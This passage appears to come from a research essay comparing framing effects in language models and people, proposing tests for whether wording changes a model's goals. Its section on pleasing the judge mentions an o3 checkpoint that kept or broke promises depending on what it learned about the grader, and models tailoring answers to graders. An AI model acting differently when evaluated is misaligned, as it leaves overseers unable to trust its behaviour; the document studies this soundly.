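In an older experiment, reported in *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023), people rated a medicine's effectiveness at 5.2 after a positive description and 4.6 after a negative one. GPT-3.5 rated it 5 and 4. The effect size ratio is the model's shift divided by the human shift, 1 / 0.6, or about 1.67, which is 0.67 away from a perfect match of 1. If the model shifted only half as far as people on a second question, its ratio would be 0.5, which is 0.5 away from 1. The deviation score for the two questions would be the average of those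 distances, about 0.58.

The ratio is imprecise because the human effect in its denominator is imprecise. A rough calculation from the medicine study's test statistic gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.91 points for the human effect. Even if we treat GPT-3.5's one-point shift as exact, the ratio could be anywhere from 1.1 to 3.4.

In Mühlenbernd's study, all three models matched the direction of all ten human effects, but their deviation scores were 0.39, 0.54 and 1.48. The study also tested whether instructions based on theories of conversation would help. One prompt included an example of reasoning about whether an approximate answer suited its context. Another told the model to consider several things the speaker might know or want before giving a rating, and a final version combined the two. These were the deviation scores:

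| Model | Original instructions | Example about context | Speaker's knowledge and motives | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.48 | 2.09 | 0.85 | 1.34 |

Asking the models to consider the speaker's knowledge and motives brought Claude and Gemini closer to people but made almost no difference to GPT-4o-mini. Mühlenbernd suggests that attention to uncertainty about the speaker keeps a model from exaggerating. A simpler possible explanation is that the prompt, which asked for a "balanced" evaluation and warned against assuming a single motive, pushed ratings toward the middle without making the models reason about the speaker. That would help Claude and Gemini, which exaggerated, and do little for GPT-4o-mini, which mostly didn't. The prompt also told the models to list possible reasons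 but reply with only a number, so a model that doesn't reason before answering had nowhere to work them out. A prompt that asked for balance without mentioning the speaker would test whether the request for balance is enough to produce the effect.

A model that responded identically to "500" and "about 500" would have a ratio of 0 on every effect and a deviation score of exactly 1, which is better than the score of Gemini, which got every direction right. The score also doesn't reflect the sign of an effect, so Mühlenbernd checked direction separately. Nobody tested whether people who say "about 500 dollars" really are less competent, so even a perfect score would mean only that a model's ratings of speakers match people's.

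Newer models have replaced all three of these, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. But there is broader support for the finding that models match the direction of human effects more easily than their size. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) cites a replication of 156 psychology and management experiments in which language models often magnified the human effects.

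### Agreement on ordinary sentences

Another way to compare models with people is to test whether the same sentences shift the judgments of both. Lior, Naccache and Stanovsky (2025), in *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*, took 1,000 statements from Amazon reviews, half positive and half negative. They used GPT-4 to add a clause with the opposite sentiment to each one. For example, praise for a pot was followed by regret that it was slightly too small. Five crowdworkers then judged whether each result was positive or negative overall. The number whose judgment matched the sentiment of the added clause, from 0 to 5, measured how far the clause had shifted human opinion.

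The researchers gave the same sentences to eleven models and correlated each model's shifts with the human ones. The correlation was 0.52 for GPT-3.5, the lowest of the group, 0.57 for GPT-4o and 0.61 for GPT-5-mini. Adding a positive remark to a complaint shifted people's responses more than adding a complaint to praise, and the same was true of every model except GPT-4o.

Some disagreements followed a pattern. All five people still considered "I love it! But it's too expensive" positive, while GPT-5-mini's answer reflected the complaint. People seem to have treated the price as a minor reservation, whereas the model gave more weight to the clause after "but".

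The added clause contains new information, so these are not framing effects in the sense used for the startup question. A reader who thinks less of a pot after learning that it is too small is responding to a fact about the pot. Lior and colleagues say that they use a broad definition of framing. Their results are evidence about how models weigh mixed messages, but they don't show what a model infers from a choice between equivalent phrases.

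A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the shifts. If a model's judgments shifted exactly twice as far as people's on every sentence, the correlation would be 1 and the effect size ratio would be 2. A correlation can also miss changes in how a model judges a single sentence. When the researchers replaced the added clause with a different one of the same sentiment, the models' judgments changed in about 55% of cases, though the overall preference for silver linings remained.

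The human benchmark may contain some machine judgments, since crowdworkers can ask a language model for the answers. To check, Lior and colleagues had eight graduate students label 160 sentences under supervision. Oddly, the students agreed with the models about 2 percentage points more than with the other people. All but one of the crowdworkers leaned more toward the human consensus than the students did. This is evidence against copying, although a sample this small can't rule out some.

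### The same verdict with different motives

Two readers can judge someone the same way but infer different motives. Wu and Dreher tested this with a story about a physician who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatments that never took place. The physician either says nothing or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Two samples of 125 and 742 people had rated the physician's moral character and possible motives on six-point scales. Five models answered the same questions, each simulating 200 participants for every version of the story.

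In the smaller sample's version of the story, the models' average character ratings for the four outcomes correlated with the human averages at 0.90 or higher. Their views of the motives were quite different. This is how ratings changed when the physician reported the fraud instead of keeping quiet, with GPT-4o as the example and the effect size ratios calculated from the published changes:

| Rating | People | GPT-4o | Effect size ratio |
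|---|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +2.27 | 1.8 |
| Sense of duty | +2.55 | +3.62 | 1.4 |
| Wish to help others | −0.01 | +2.60 | 260 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −0.73 | 0.9 |
| Wish to harm the colleague | +0.66 | −0.15 | 0.2 |

People thought better of a physician who reported the fraud, but they did not think the physician was more eager to help others, and they suspected more hostility. All five models rated the physician as more eager to help. The ratio of 260 for this effect is meaningless because it comes from dividing by a human effect of almost zero. On hostility, the model moved in the opposite direction from people, though the ratio of 0.2 could be mistaken for a weaker shift in the same direction. Mühlenbernd's score would have left out the row for eagerness to help, since it counts only effects that people show.

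People who saw more hostility in the physician rated the physician's character lower, and this link was significantly weaker in four of the five models than in people. Both ratings came from the same response, so neither result shows that perceived hostility caused the lower character ratings.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, but the pattern has persisted. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026), four newer Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, gave a physician who reported the fraud higher ratings for helpfulness and lower ratings for selfishness and hostility than people did.

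Wu and Shi then looked inside a smaller open model, Gemma 4 12B, to see whether its ratings matched its internal activity. They trained linear probes on short texts that state someone's motive outright. They put the probe's reading and the model's own rating on a common scale, where 1 is the level for texts that state the motive and 0 is the level for texts that state an opposing one. When the physician reported the fraud to the hospital, the results were:

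| Motive | Internal reading | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Wish to help others | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Wish to harm the colleague | 0.10 | −0.02 |

For the two selfish or hostile motives, the model's rating did not differ significantly from the internal reading, so the model appears to report these inferences fairly faithfully rather than understate them. For duty and helpfulness, the rating was well above the internal reading, so an experimenter who asked the model what it had inferred would get an inflated answer. The probes can detect only one simple kind of internal signal, however, so a low reading doesn't prove that the model has no internal representation of the motive.

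Gemma could attribute malice when the story supplied a motive. In a similar story about an insurance employee, 8.5% to 16.3% of people's written explanations mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass colleagues, depending on what the employee did. At most 1% of Gemma's explanations did. When Wu and Shi added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, Gemma's share rose to between 55% and 93%. When they instead added an irrelevant sentence about moving an armchair, it was 7% or less. In terms of Bayes' rule, Gemma's prior probability of malice appears to be low.

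The physician is fictional, so we can't check either reading against a true motive, and the models' charitable reading could be as reasonable as the human one. But the difference matters for framing experiments. After the gloomy version of the startup question, one reader might infer that the user is nervous about money, and another that the user distrusts the friend. Both would advise caution about the investment, but they would probably give different advice if the user then asked whether to go on vacation with the friend.

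### People may choose words differently for a machine

All these benchmarks come from people interpreting other people. People typing to an assistant may choose words for different reasons than when they talk to a person, and in the user study described earlier, participants expected more information and practical help from an AI than from a person. A model could therefore misread its user even if it interpreted the message exactly as a human listener would.

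Human listeners adjust to who is speaking. Someone who hears "pick up the tall cup" normally assumes that there is a short one nearby, since otherwise "tall" would be unnecessary. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes an experiment in which listeners drew this inference from an ordinary speaker. They apparently stopped doing so with a speaker whom the experimenters had introduced as having a language impairment, and who kept mislabeling objects and adding needless words. Listeners can't infer anything from extra words that a speaker had no particular reason to add. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) raises the same issue for missing information, asking whether people fill in what an alert leaves unsaid when a machine wrote it.

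For the startup question, the difference could change the right answer. In the earlier calculation, keen users mentioned the chance of success 70% of the time and wary ones 30%, which made "no" the best answer to the gloomy version. Suppose those figures describe how people talk to friends. When asking an assistant, people might often paste in whichever number the pitch used, which could move the figures to 55% and 45%. The probability that the user is keen after the gloomy wording would then be 45%. Under the values in the earlier table, "uncertain" is worth 0.6 and "no" is worth 0.55, so the assistant should answer "uncertain" to both wordings, even though a friend would be right to switch to "no" after the gloomy one.

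The difference could also go the other way if people are more candid with a machine and their words reveal more. Testing this requires new speaker data. Researchers could give half of the participants some reason to worry about an investment, randomly assign everyone to ask either a friend or an AI for advice, and count how often people in each of the four resulting groups mention the chance of failure.

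Having a language model write the messages would be cheaper, but models may be poor stand-ins for speakers. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (Sieker and Zarrieß, 2026) tested 14 models on both judging and producing appropriate language. One task used questions with a false assumption, such as asking the age of the current king of France. Many models were much better at recognizing a good response than at giving one, and judging an item correctly did not reliably predict producing it correctly. A model could therefore interpret users' wording well and still write unrealistic examples of it.

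### When a model moves further than people

Chandramouli and Gernand found framing gaps in models without information cards that were 1.4 to 4.2 times as large as the 19-point difference among students who opened no more than one card. These ratios can't show how the effect of wording differed between models and students, because the students' scenarios also differed in topic and order.

Even a well-matched comparison of percentages can exaggerate the difference in what people and models infer. Ge and colleagues found that language models were generally more decisive than human participants, meaning that they chose the same option more consistently when a question was repeated. Suppose that the probability of choosing the safe option is $1/(1+e^{-\alpha v})$, where $v$ is how much better it seems than the gamble and $\alpha$ is decisiveness. If a change of wording lowers $v$ from 0.5 to −0.5,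 a chooser with $\alpha = 1$ goes from picking the safe option 62% of the time to 38%, a gap of 24 points. With $\alpha = 5$, the same change in $v$ produces a gap of 85 points. A human percentage also combines many people with different attitudes to risk, only some of whom are close to switching, whereas running a model repeatedly is more like asking one person the same question many times.

The size of a model's shift can also depend on features of the prompt unrelated to the frame. gpt-oss-120b showed a larger framing effect than people did only when the prompt named the experiment. When Bose also gave the model a persona, the effect reversed, and the model preferred the gamble under gain wording.

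A model that shifts more than human listeners may be more accurate than they are. In the dice example, speakers' habits justify a gap of 49 points between the two reports. If human listeners shifted by 20 points and a model by 45, the effect size ratio would be 2.25, and the model would be exaggerating by Mühlenbernd's measure, even though its shift would be much closer to the justified 49 points than theirs.

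Speaker data can show when a shift in belief is too large to be rational. Let $k$ be the odds that the user is keen after the hopeful wording, divided by the odds after the gloomy wording. Bayes' rule makes $k$ the same whatever the reader believed beforehand, and the largest possible gap between the two probabilities is

$$\frac{\sqrt{k} - 1}{\sqrt{k} + 1}$$

With the original figures of 70% and 30%, $k$ is about 5.4 and the largest gap is 40 points, when the reader starts at 50%. If a model's estimate of the probability that the user is keen moves by 60 points, that shift is larger than those speakers' habits can justify, whatever the starting estimate. This limit applies only to the estimate. A much smaller shift can justify changing the advice from "uncertain" to "no" if the two answers were almost equally good.

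## Which remaining sensitivity would be evidence of unstable goals

A model's advice may still change with the wording after an experimenter has accounted for sampling noise and for anything the model could reasonably infer about the requester. One possible conclusion is that the wording changes what the model is trying to achieve. That conclusion depends on five premises:

1. The model's choices differ between frames by more than chance would produce.
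2. The frames give the model no reason to change its beliefs about the facts or the requester.
3. A stable goal would rank one option above the other, so at most one of the two choices could serve it.
4. The model's choices reflect its goal, and not a misreading of the question or a habitual reaction to certain words.
5. The goal concerns the decision itself, not the approval of whoever judges the answer.

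Repeated sampling tests the premise about chance, and telling the model that the wording was chosen at random tests the premise about beliefs. *Robust Is Salient* (2026) reran a base prompt and got the same choice in all 3,500 cases, whereas two other framings changed the chosen option on 41 to 104 of 142 items whose best answer had stayed the same. But the paper treats the base prompt's zero changes as only a lower bound on the noise, because the other framings used longer prompts. An experimenter should therefore rerun every framed prompt as well as the base prompt.

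The remaining three premises are harder to establish.

### Options that a stable goal doesn't rank

Economists build the premise about ranking into the *completeness* axiom, which requires a rational chooser to prefer one of any two options or value them exactly equally. McKenzie and colleagues see no good reason to require this. For example, someone may value a hat at between $10 and $20 without having an exact price above which they would rather keep the money.

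McKenzie and colleagues call this value imprecision, and it also affects how people weigh one attribute against another. In their example, a chooser cares two to three times as much about one attribute as about another. If $w$ is that weight, an item that scores 5 on both attributes is worth $5w + 5$. This is $w - 1$ more than an item that scores 4 on the first attribute and 6 on the second, and $w - 1$ is positive for every weight between 2 and 3. If the second item scores 4 and 7.5 instead, the difference is $w - 2.5$, which could be anything from −0.5 to 0.5. The chooser's values don't determine which of these two items is better, so picking one under one frame and the other under another would not be a mistake.

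A *sweetening test* can distinguish an exact tie from having no ranking. Suppose the second item's score rises from 7.5 to 7.6. If the two items had been exactly tied, the second would now rank higher. If the weight could be anything from 2 to 3, the items would remain unranked until the second item's score passed 8.

To try this on a model, an experimenter could use neutral wording to ask whether the user should buy a share of the friend's startup for $8,000 or keep the savings, and then cut the price to $7,950. Researchers often infer rankings from choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a single score and sets the log-odds of a choice equal to the difference in scores. If $a$ is the share at full price, $a^+$ the same share at the lower price and $b$ the savings, it follows that

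$$\text{log-odds}(a^+ \text{ over } b) = \text{log-odds}(a^+ \text{ over } a) + \text{log-odds}(a \text{ over } b)$$

Suppose the model picks the cheaper share over the same share at full price in 95% of runs, and picks the full-price share over the savings account in 50%. It should then pick the cheaper share over the savings account in 95% of runs. If the rate stays near 50%, the model probably has no ranking of the share and the savings account. This isn't certain, because two prices for the same share are much easier to compare than a share and a savings account. McKenzie and colleagues distinguish between having no ranking and being unable to work out which option is best, and either could produce this result.

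#### Forced answers

Making a model pick an option doesn't reveal whether it had a ranking. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, descriptions of people's preferences and asked questions that those preferences left open. In one task, the models compared two bundles of items when neither bundle was better item by item. All four nearly always favored the bundle containing the highest-ranked item, even when that bundle held nothing else and the other held 20 items. They rarely mentioned assuming a rule. The task concerned people's preferences, but a model might also fill gaps in its own preferences by assuming a rule, with the wording determining which one it uses.

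Some measures of completeness would not detect this. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) counts a model's preferences as perfectly complete if the model gives no probability to answers outside the menu, so a model that effectively flipped a coin between A and B would still count as having perfectly complete preferences.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) instead let models answer "Equal" or "Depends" in moral dilemmas, and treated frequent use of these answers as a sign of indeterminate preferences. This is an improvement, although "Equal" could mean either an exact tie or no ranking. Extra options can also distort the answers. When Hosseini and colleagues added a choice saying there was not enough information, Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked it for some questions that did have an answer.

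#### When arbitrary choices become costly

Sher and McKenzie, in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, conclude that when values are imprecise, a framing effect in a single choice is neither good nor bad, as long as the chooser never picks an option that is definitely worse. But several choices can combine badly. In an invented example, an assistant prefers a sure gain of $49 to a 50% chance of $100. In a separate decision, it prefers a 50% chance of losing $100 to a sure loss of $50. Together, these choices leave its user either $49 ahead or $51 behind, with equal probability. The opposite choices would have left the user $50 ahead or $50 behind, which is better by a dollar either way. McKenzie and colleagues describe a study by Kahneman and Tversky in which people's choices combined in this way.

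Agents with incomplete preferences can avoid such losses. Mandler (2025), in *The Rationality of Choice*, argues that they can do this by keeping what they have unless they get a clearly better offer. McKenzie and colleagues, drawing on the rational analysis in *Choices without preferences* (2025), add that people can carry an arbitrary choice forward into later decisions. A model that starts each conversation with no memory of the last one can't do that, so its arbitrary choices could add up to a harmful pattern even if its goal never changed.

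### Frames as perspectives

Preferences can also be incomplete because values conflict. In an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, a student can't decide whether to stay with his mother or leave to fight the Nazis. His duties as a son conflict with his duties as a citizen, and he has no further principle to settle the matter.

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that it can be rational to value the same outcome differently under different descriptions. One of his examples is Agamemnon, who must sacrifice his daughter to the goddess Artemis for the sake of the Greek fleet. Lau describes the puzzle in *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle*. Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, but he prefers failing them to murdering his daughter, even though he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter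 are the same act. Bermúdez thinks that each description brings out real reasons, and that a rational person should be able to see the situation from both perspectives.

Lau replies that these preferences hold only when all else is equal. Someone who prefers coffee to tea can still choose tea over an overpriced, watery coffee. Once Agamemnon has considered everything, he can rank the actual options, and how they are described shouldn't matter. Weisel and Zultan (2022), in *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives*, similarly object that Bermúdez confuses preferences about particular outcomes with preferences about aspects of outcomes. *Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality* (2022) emphasizes that Agamemnon knows both descriptions refer to one outcome, which undermines the claim that his preferences apply only to the outcome under a description.

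Sher and McKenzie are more sympathetic to Bermúdez, but they treat value conflict as one more source of incomplete preferences. This view seems easier to defend because it allows for framing effects without requiring anyone to value one outcome in two ways. They acknowledge that it leaves open how a rational person should reconcile the conflicting values.

Even if Bermúdez is right, his argument probably justifies few of the framing effects in language models. Agamemnon has both descriptions in mind and is still moved by each, whereas a model in a typical experiment is given only one. When Zhang and colleagues put both probabilities in the prompt, changes in the recommendation fell to about the noise level.

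#### Several rankings in one model

There is some evidence that a model's choices can reflect more than one ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven open-weight models compare pairs drawn from 50 items in each of four tasks. The tasks included choosing the funnier of two jokes and choosing which person a runaway car should hit.

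If a model had a single ranking plus independent noise, and it usually picked A over B and B over C, it would pick A over C at least as often as it made either of those choices. The models broke this rule more than noise could explain, even when the prompt and the order of the options stayed the same. For example, gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but it strongly favored sacrificing the old woman over the athlete.

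The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which each answer comes from one of several consistent rankings, picked at random. This model often predicted the choices better than a single ranking did. For the moral dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1 for Gemma 4 31B to almost 5 for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

These rankings don't necessarily represent different values, since several models also seemed to have multiple rankings of atomic half-lives, which are a matter of fact. The inconsistency also remained when the wording was fixed, so it isn't evidence that wording changes a model's goals. To show that, an experimenter would have to find that a frame changes how often each ranking determines the answer.

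### A stable goal with a misread question

A model can pursue the same goal under both frames and still give different answers because it misreads one of them. The misreading could come from an automatic inference that persists despite the disclosure, or from a learned reaction to phrases such as "not turning out well".

Hwang and colleagues looked for causes inside their three small models by calculating which words the hidden states at the point of decision made most likely. When they stressed an option's short-term or long-term consequences, those words included "immediate" and "instantly" in one model. This suggests that the model had come to represent an option as urgent, which is closer to a changed belief than a changed goal.

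Hwang and colleagues interpret the larger effect of value-laden rewrites as a reorganization of the model's values, which would be much closer to unstable goals. But the words the hidden states favored were mostly fragments from various languages, so they give this interpretation little direct support. Anchoring the models to fixed values reduced the number of changed decisions, but a clear standard might make answers more consistent whatever caused the inconsistency.

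Experimenters should be able to distinguish a misreading from a changed goal by where the effect appears. If the phrase "not turning out well" distorts how the model reads a question, it should also cause mistakes on factual questions that contain it, such as which of two startups is more likely to succeed. If the phrase instead makes the model give more weight to protecting savings, its factual answers should stay accurate, but its later choices should become more cautious even when the questions don't repeat the phrase.

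*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) compared 30 models' preference for long-term options across eight scenarios. The preference shifted by more than 20 percentage points in some models and barely moved in others. Such a shift may be sensible if the scenarios call for different priorities, so a test of recurrence should repeat the same pair of frames in many scenarios and check whether changing the frame shifts the preference in the same direction each time.

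### A stable goal of pleasing the judge

Advice can also look erratic when a model is consistently trying to please someone, like the o3 checkpoint that kept or broke promises depending on what it had learned about the grader. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, measured a related trade-off between honesty and kindness. In one of their scenarios, a speaker privately gives a friend's cake between one and five stars, and the language model picks what the speaker would say about it, such as "not amazing". The researchers fitted the answers to a formula for the value of each remark $u$:

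$$U(u) = \omega_{\text{inf}}\, U_{\text{inf}}(u) + \omega_{\text{soc}}\, U_{\text{soc}}(u) + \omega_{\text{pre}}\, U_{\text{pre}}(u)$$

Here $U_{\text{inf}}$ is how well the remark conveys the speaker's real opinion, and $U_{\text{soc}}$ is how good it makes the listener feel. $U_{\text{pre}}$ is how well it conveys the balance of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to be seen as having. The weights $\omega$ describe how much each one matters.

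When the researchers told models to be informative or to make someone feel good, the weights shifted in predictable ways, and by more than people's weights did under the same instructions. If the weights are the model's goals, its goals changed. But a model with a single higher-level goal of following instructions would produce the same results.

A frame could work like a mild instruction. After the gloomy version of the startup question, a model might put more weight on protecting savings because it has learned that graders reward caution when users mention failure. Its priorities in giving advice would then change even though it still aimed to earn a good grade. An experimenter who claims that a model's goals are unstable therefore has to say whether they mean these priorities or the underlying goal. If they mean the underlying goal, they would also have to test whether the shift follows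 what the grader rewards, for example by training copies of the model to hold opposite beliefs about graders and users.

### Criteria for stronger evidence

No single result can rule out all of these alternatives. The case for unstable goals is stronger if the shift meets six criteria, each of which addresses a different explanation:

| The shift in the model's choices... | Explanation it counts against |
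|---|---|
| Survives a random-wording disclosure that the model believes | Intent inference that the model can revise |
| Exceeds both sampling noise and the differences between paraphrases | Chance or an unlucky choice of sentence |
| Contradicts what the model reports inferring about the requester | Intent inference that persists despite the disclosure |
| Reverses a choice that the model otherwise ranks clearly | Incomplete preferences |
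| Recurs across tasks, including ones that don't repeat the phrase | A reaction to particular words |
| Carries a cost by a standard that the model stated beforehand | Harmless arbitrary choice |

The disclosure and noise criteria come from existing experimental designs. The clear-rankings criterion adapts Sher and McKenzie's condition that choosers never pick a definitely worse option, and the cost criterion builds on Mandler's argument that agents can avoid harm. The reported-inferences and recurrence criteria are new proposals, as is the combination of all six, which no experiment has validated.

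The clear ranking has to be clear given the model's usual goal, but not given every possible goal. If the gloomy wording made a model pay $8,000 for a share it could have bought for $7,950, the choice would look like a simple mistake rather than the result of a new goal, because almost nobody's goals favor paying more. A better test is an offer in which the friend guarantees to repay $7,500 if the startup fails. If the model recommends this investment in 98% of runs under neutral wording, and still does so when the guarantee is slightly lower, then consistently refusing it under the gloomy wording would be a clear reversal. That reversal would make sense for an adviser that had become much more concerned about losing money.

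To test whether the sensitivity loses money, the experimenter could first ask the model, under neutral wording, whether it is acceptable to pay a fee to reverse a decision when no facts have changed. If it says no, the experimenter can put it in charge of the savings and send updates that alternate between the hopeful and gloomy wordings. If the model moves the money each time, at $25 per move, then after ten moves the money is back where it started, minus $250. A model with incomplete preferences could avoid this loss by leaving the money alone. But a model that misreads each update might also pay the fees, so the loss shows a defect without identifying its cause.

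The reported-inference criterion deserves the least weight, because Zhou and colleagues found that models often don't mention what influenced them. Recurrence probably deserves the most. An experimenter could test for it the way Murthy and colleagues checked their fitted weights, by predicting choices that were not used in the fitting. The experimenter would use half of the tasks to estimate how much a model values growth and safety under the gloomy frame, then use those weights to predict its choices in the other half. The predictions should be accurate if the frame changed the model's goal, but not if the model was reacting to words in unrelated ways.

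### Whether the model's own verdict should count

Another possible standard is whether the chooser thinks its answers should match. Kahneman and Tversky eventually left it to participants to decide whether two frames differed enough to justify different choices. They also reported that people who saw that their answers conflicted wanted to be consistent. McKenzie and colleagues point out that this report relied on anecdotes. In two 1993 experiments by Frisch, only 69% and 47% of people who showed a framing effect on the disease problem said they should have treated the frames the same.

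McKenzie and colleagues asked people about this more systematically. In their first experiment, a doctor could say either that a treatment cures 80% of patients or that 20% remain sick, and a pie chart made the equivalence obvious. Just over half of the participants thought it would be in a patient's best interest to be influenced by the doctor's choice of words. Reading arguments for or against this view had no significant effect.

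In the second experiment, participants rated how lean some ground beef was compared with other beef on the market, once when it was described as "85% lean" and once as "15% fat". The two ratings differed for 45% of participants. The researchers then put the descriptions side by side, explained that only the wording differed, and let participants revise their ratings. Only 15% did, most of them to make the two ratings match. On an 11-point scale of how reasonable it was to rate the beef differently, people who had shown a framing effect averaged 6.4, just above the midpoint, and everyone else averaged 3.3. After everyone read an argument for each side, only 2% changed their beef ratings, and the overall average reasonableness rating rose from 4.7 to 5.4.

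A third experiment used the disease problem, where the argument for responding differently appealed to multiple perspectives instead of leaked information. About 20% of participants changed their choice between frames. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated the reasonableness of doing so at 0.4 on average, and the arguments again had almost no effect. This analysis covers only the 53% of participants who correctly answered a comprehension question about the arguments.

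These results are good evidence against the claim that people generally regard their own framing effects as errors. They are weaker evidence that the effects are rational, because people may defend what they have just done. People answering the beef question also had to compare the beef with other products, and a seller's choice of words can be informative about how it compares.

A model's judgment of its own inconsistency would be even harder to interpret. Its training data probably include many claims that framing effects are irrational, so the output may call its inconsistency irrational even if the model has no standard that the inconsistency violates. The answer may also match whatever the question implies.

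The experimenter could show the model both frames and its answer to each, then ask which answer it stands by. The model's consistency when the frames are reordered may be more informative than which answer it picks. If it picks the same answer whichever frame it reads last, it seems to have a stable standard that one of the frames led it to violate. If it always picks the answer it gave to the frame it read last, the standard itself may depend on the wording. The experimenter would need to vary the order of the answers separately, since the model might just favor whichever answer comes last.

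### Three models with the same framing effect

Suppose three models show the same raw framing effect on the startup question. Each invented number below is the percentage of runs in which a model chose the cautious option under the gloomy frame, minus the percentage under the hopeful frame. The experimenter ran five paraphrases of each frame 200 times, so the standard errors are about 3 points.

| Design | Model A | Model B | Model C |
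|---|---|---|---|
| The requester chose the wording | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Chance chose the wording | 3 | 28 | 27 |
| A clerk who knows nothing about the startup chose the wording | 4 | 29 | 26 |
| The prompt states how worried the user is | 5 | 27 | 28 |
| Fresh instances get both probabilities and an estimate of the user's worry | 21 | 1 | 0 |
| Chance wording, and the share costs $50 less | 2 | 27 | 28 |
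| Chance wording, and the friend guarantees to repay $7,500 | 1 | 3 | 25 |
| Chance wording, in later choices that don't repeat the phrase | 2 | 2 | 21 |

In separate runs, when the prompt said that the wording was picked at random, all three models gave a probability of at least 95% that it was. None made noticeably more mistakes on factual questions that contained the gloomy phrase.

Model A appears to be inferring something about the user. Its framing effect differs by $D = 27$ points depending on whether the requester or chance chooses the wording. Its estimate of the user's worry is enough to produce most of the effect in instances that never saw the original wording, and stating the user's attitude removes nearly all of it. A fixed goal with changing beliefs explains all three results.

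The guarantee, which makes investing clearly better, nearly eliminates Model B's effect. The effect barely changes when chance picks the wording, so an experimenter who ran only that test might suspect unstable goals. Suppose that under neutral wording, Model B also picks the $7,950 share over the savings about as often as it picks the $8,000 share, although it nearly always prefers the cheaper of these otherwise identical shares. The most likely explanation is that its goal doesn't rank the share against the savings, and a weak habit of reacting to the gloomy phrase may settle the choice.

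Model C recommends the guaranteed investment in nearly every run under neutral wording but refuses it under the gloomy frame. It is also more cautious in later choices, yet its reports about the user's worry don't differ between frames. Suppose it also repeatedly pays fees that it had described as unacceptable. It would then meet all six criteria, and unstable goals would be a serious possibility.

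Two other explanations need checking. The gloomy phrase stays in the conversation, so it might affect the later choices directly. The experimenter could test this by putting the phrase in a quotation about something else and seeing whether the later choices still change. Model C might also be giving the answers it expects a grader to reward. This is unlikely if copies with opposite beliefs about graders and users still shift in the same direction.

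More generally, the different patterns of results support these conclusions:

| Pattern of results | Best-supported conclusion |
|---|---|
| The gap between frames is no larger than the gaps between paraphrases | No framing effect demonstrated |
| The effect shrinks under a believed disclosure, and the reported inference reproduces it | Intent inference with a stable goal |
| The effect survives the disclosure, and the same phrase causes factual mistakes or works even in an unrelated quotation | A misreading or a habitual reaction to words |
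| The effect survives the disclosure and a small improvement to one option, but not a large one | Incomplete preferences, with the wording settling the choice |
| The answers follow the grader's wishes when the grader and the user want different things | A stable goal of pleasing the grader |
| The effect reverses clear rankings, spreads to later choices and carries a cost, and the checks for misreading and for pleasing the grader find nothing | Unstable goals |
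| The effect survives the disclosure, but the model doubts or fails to register it | Undetermined |

In real models, sensitivity to wording will often have a mixture of causes. If an effect of 30 points falls to 12 when the model believes a disclosure, about 18 points probably come from inference, and only the other 12 need the further tests. Those 12 points could also have more than one cause. A model might have no ranking for most of the investments in a test set and misread the question on a few others. The experimenter should therefore check the results for individual questions before drawing a conclusion about the whole model.
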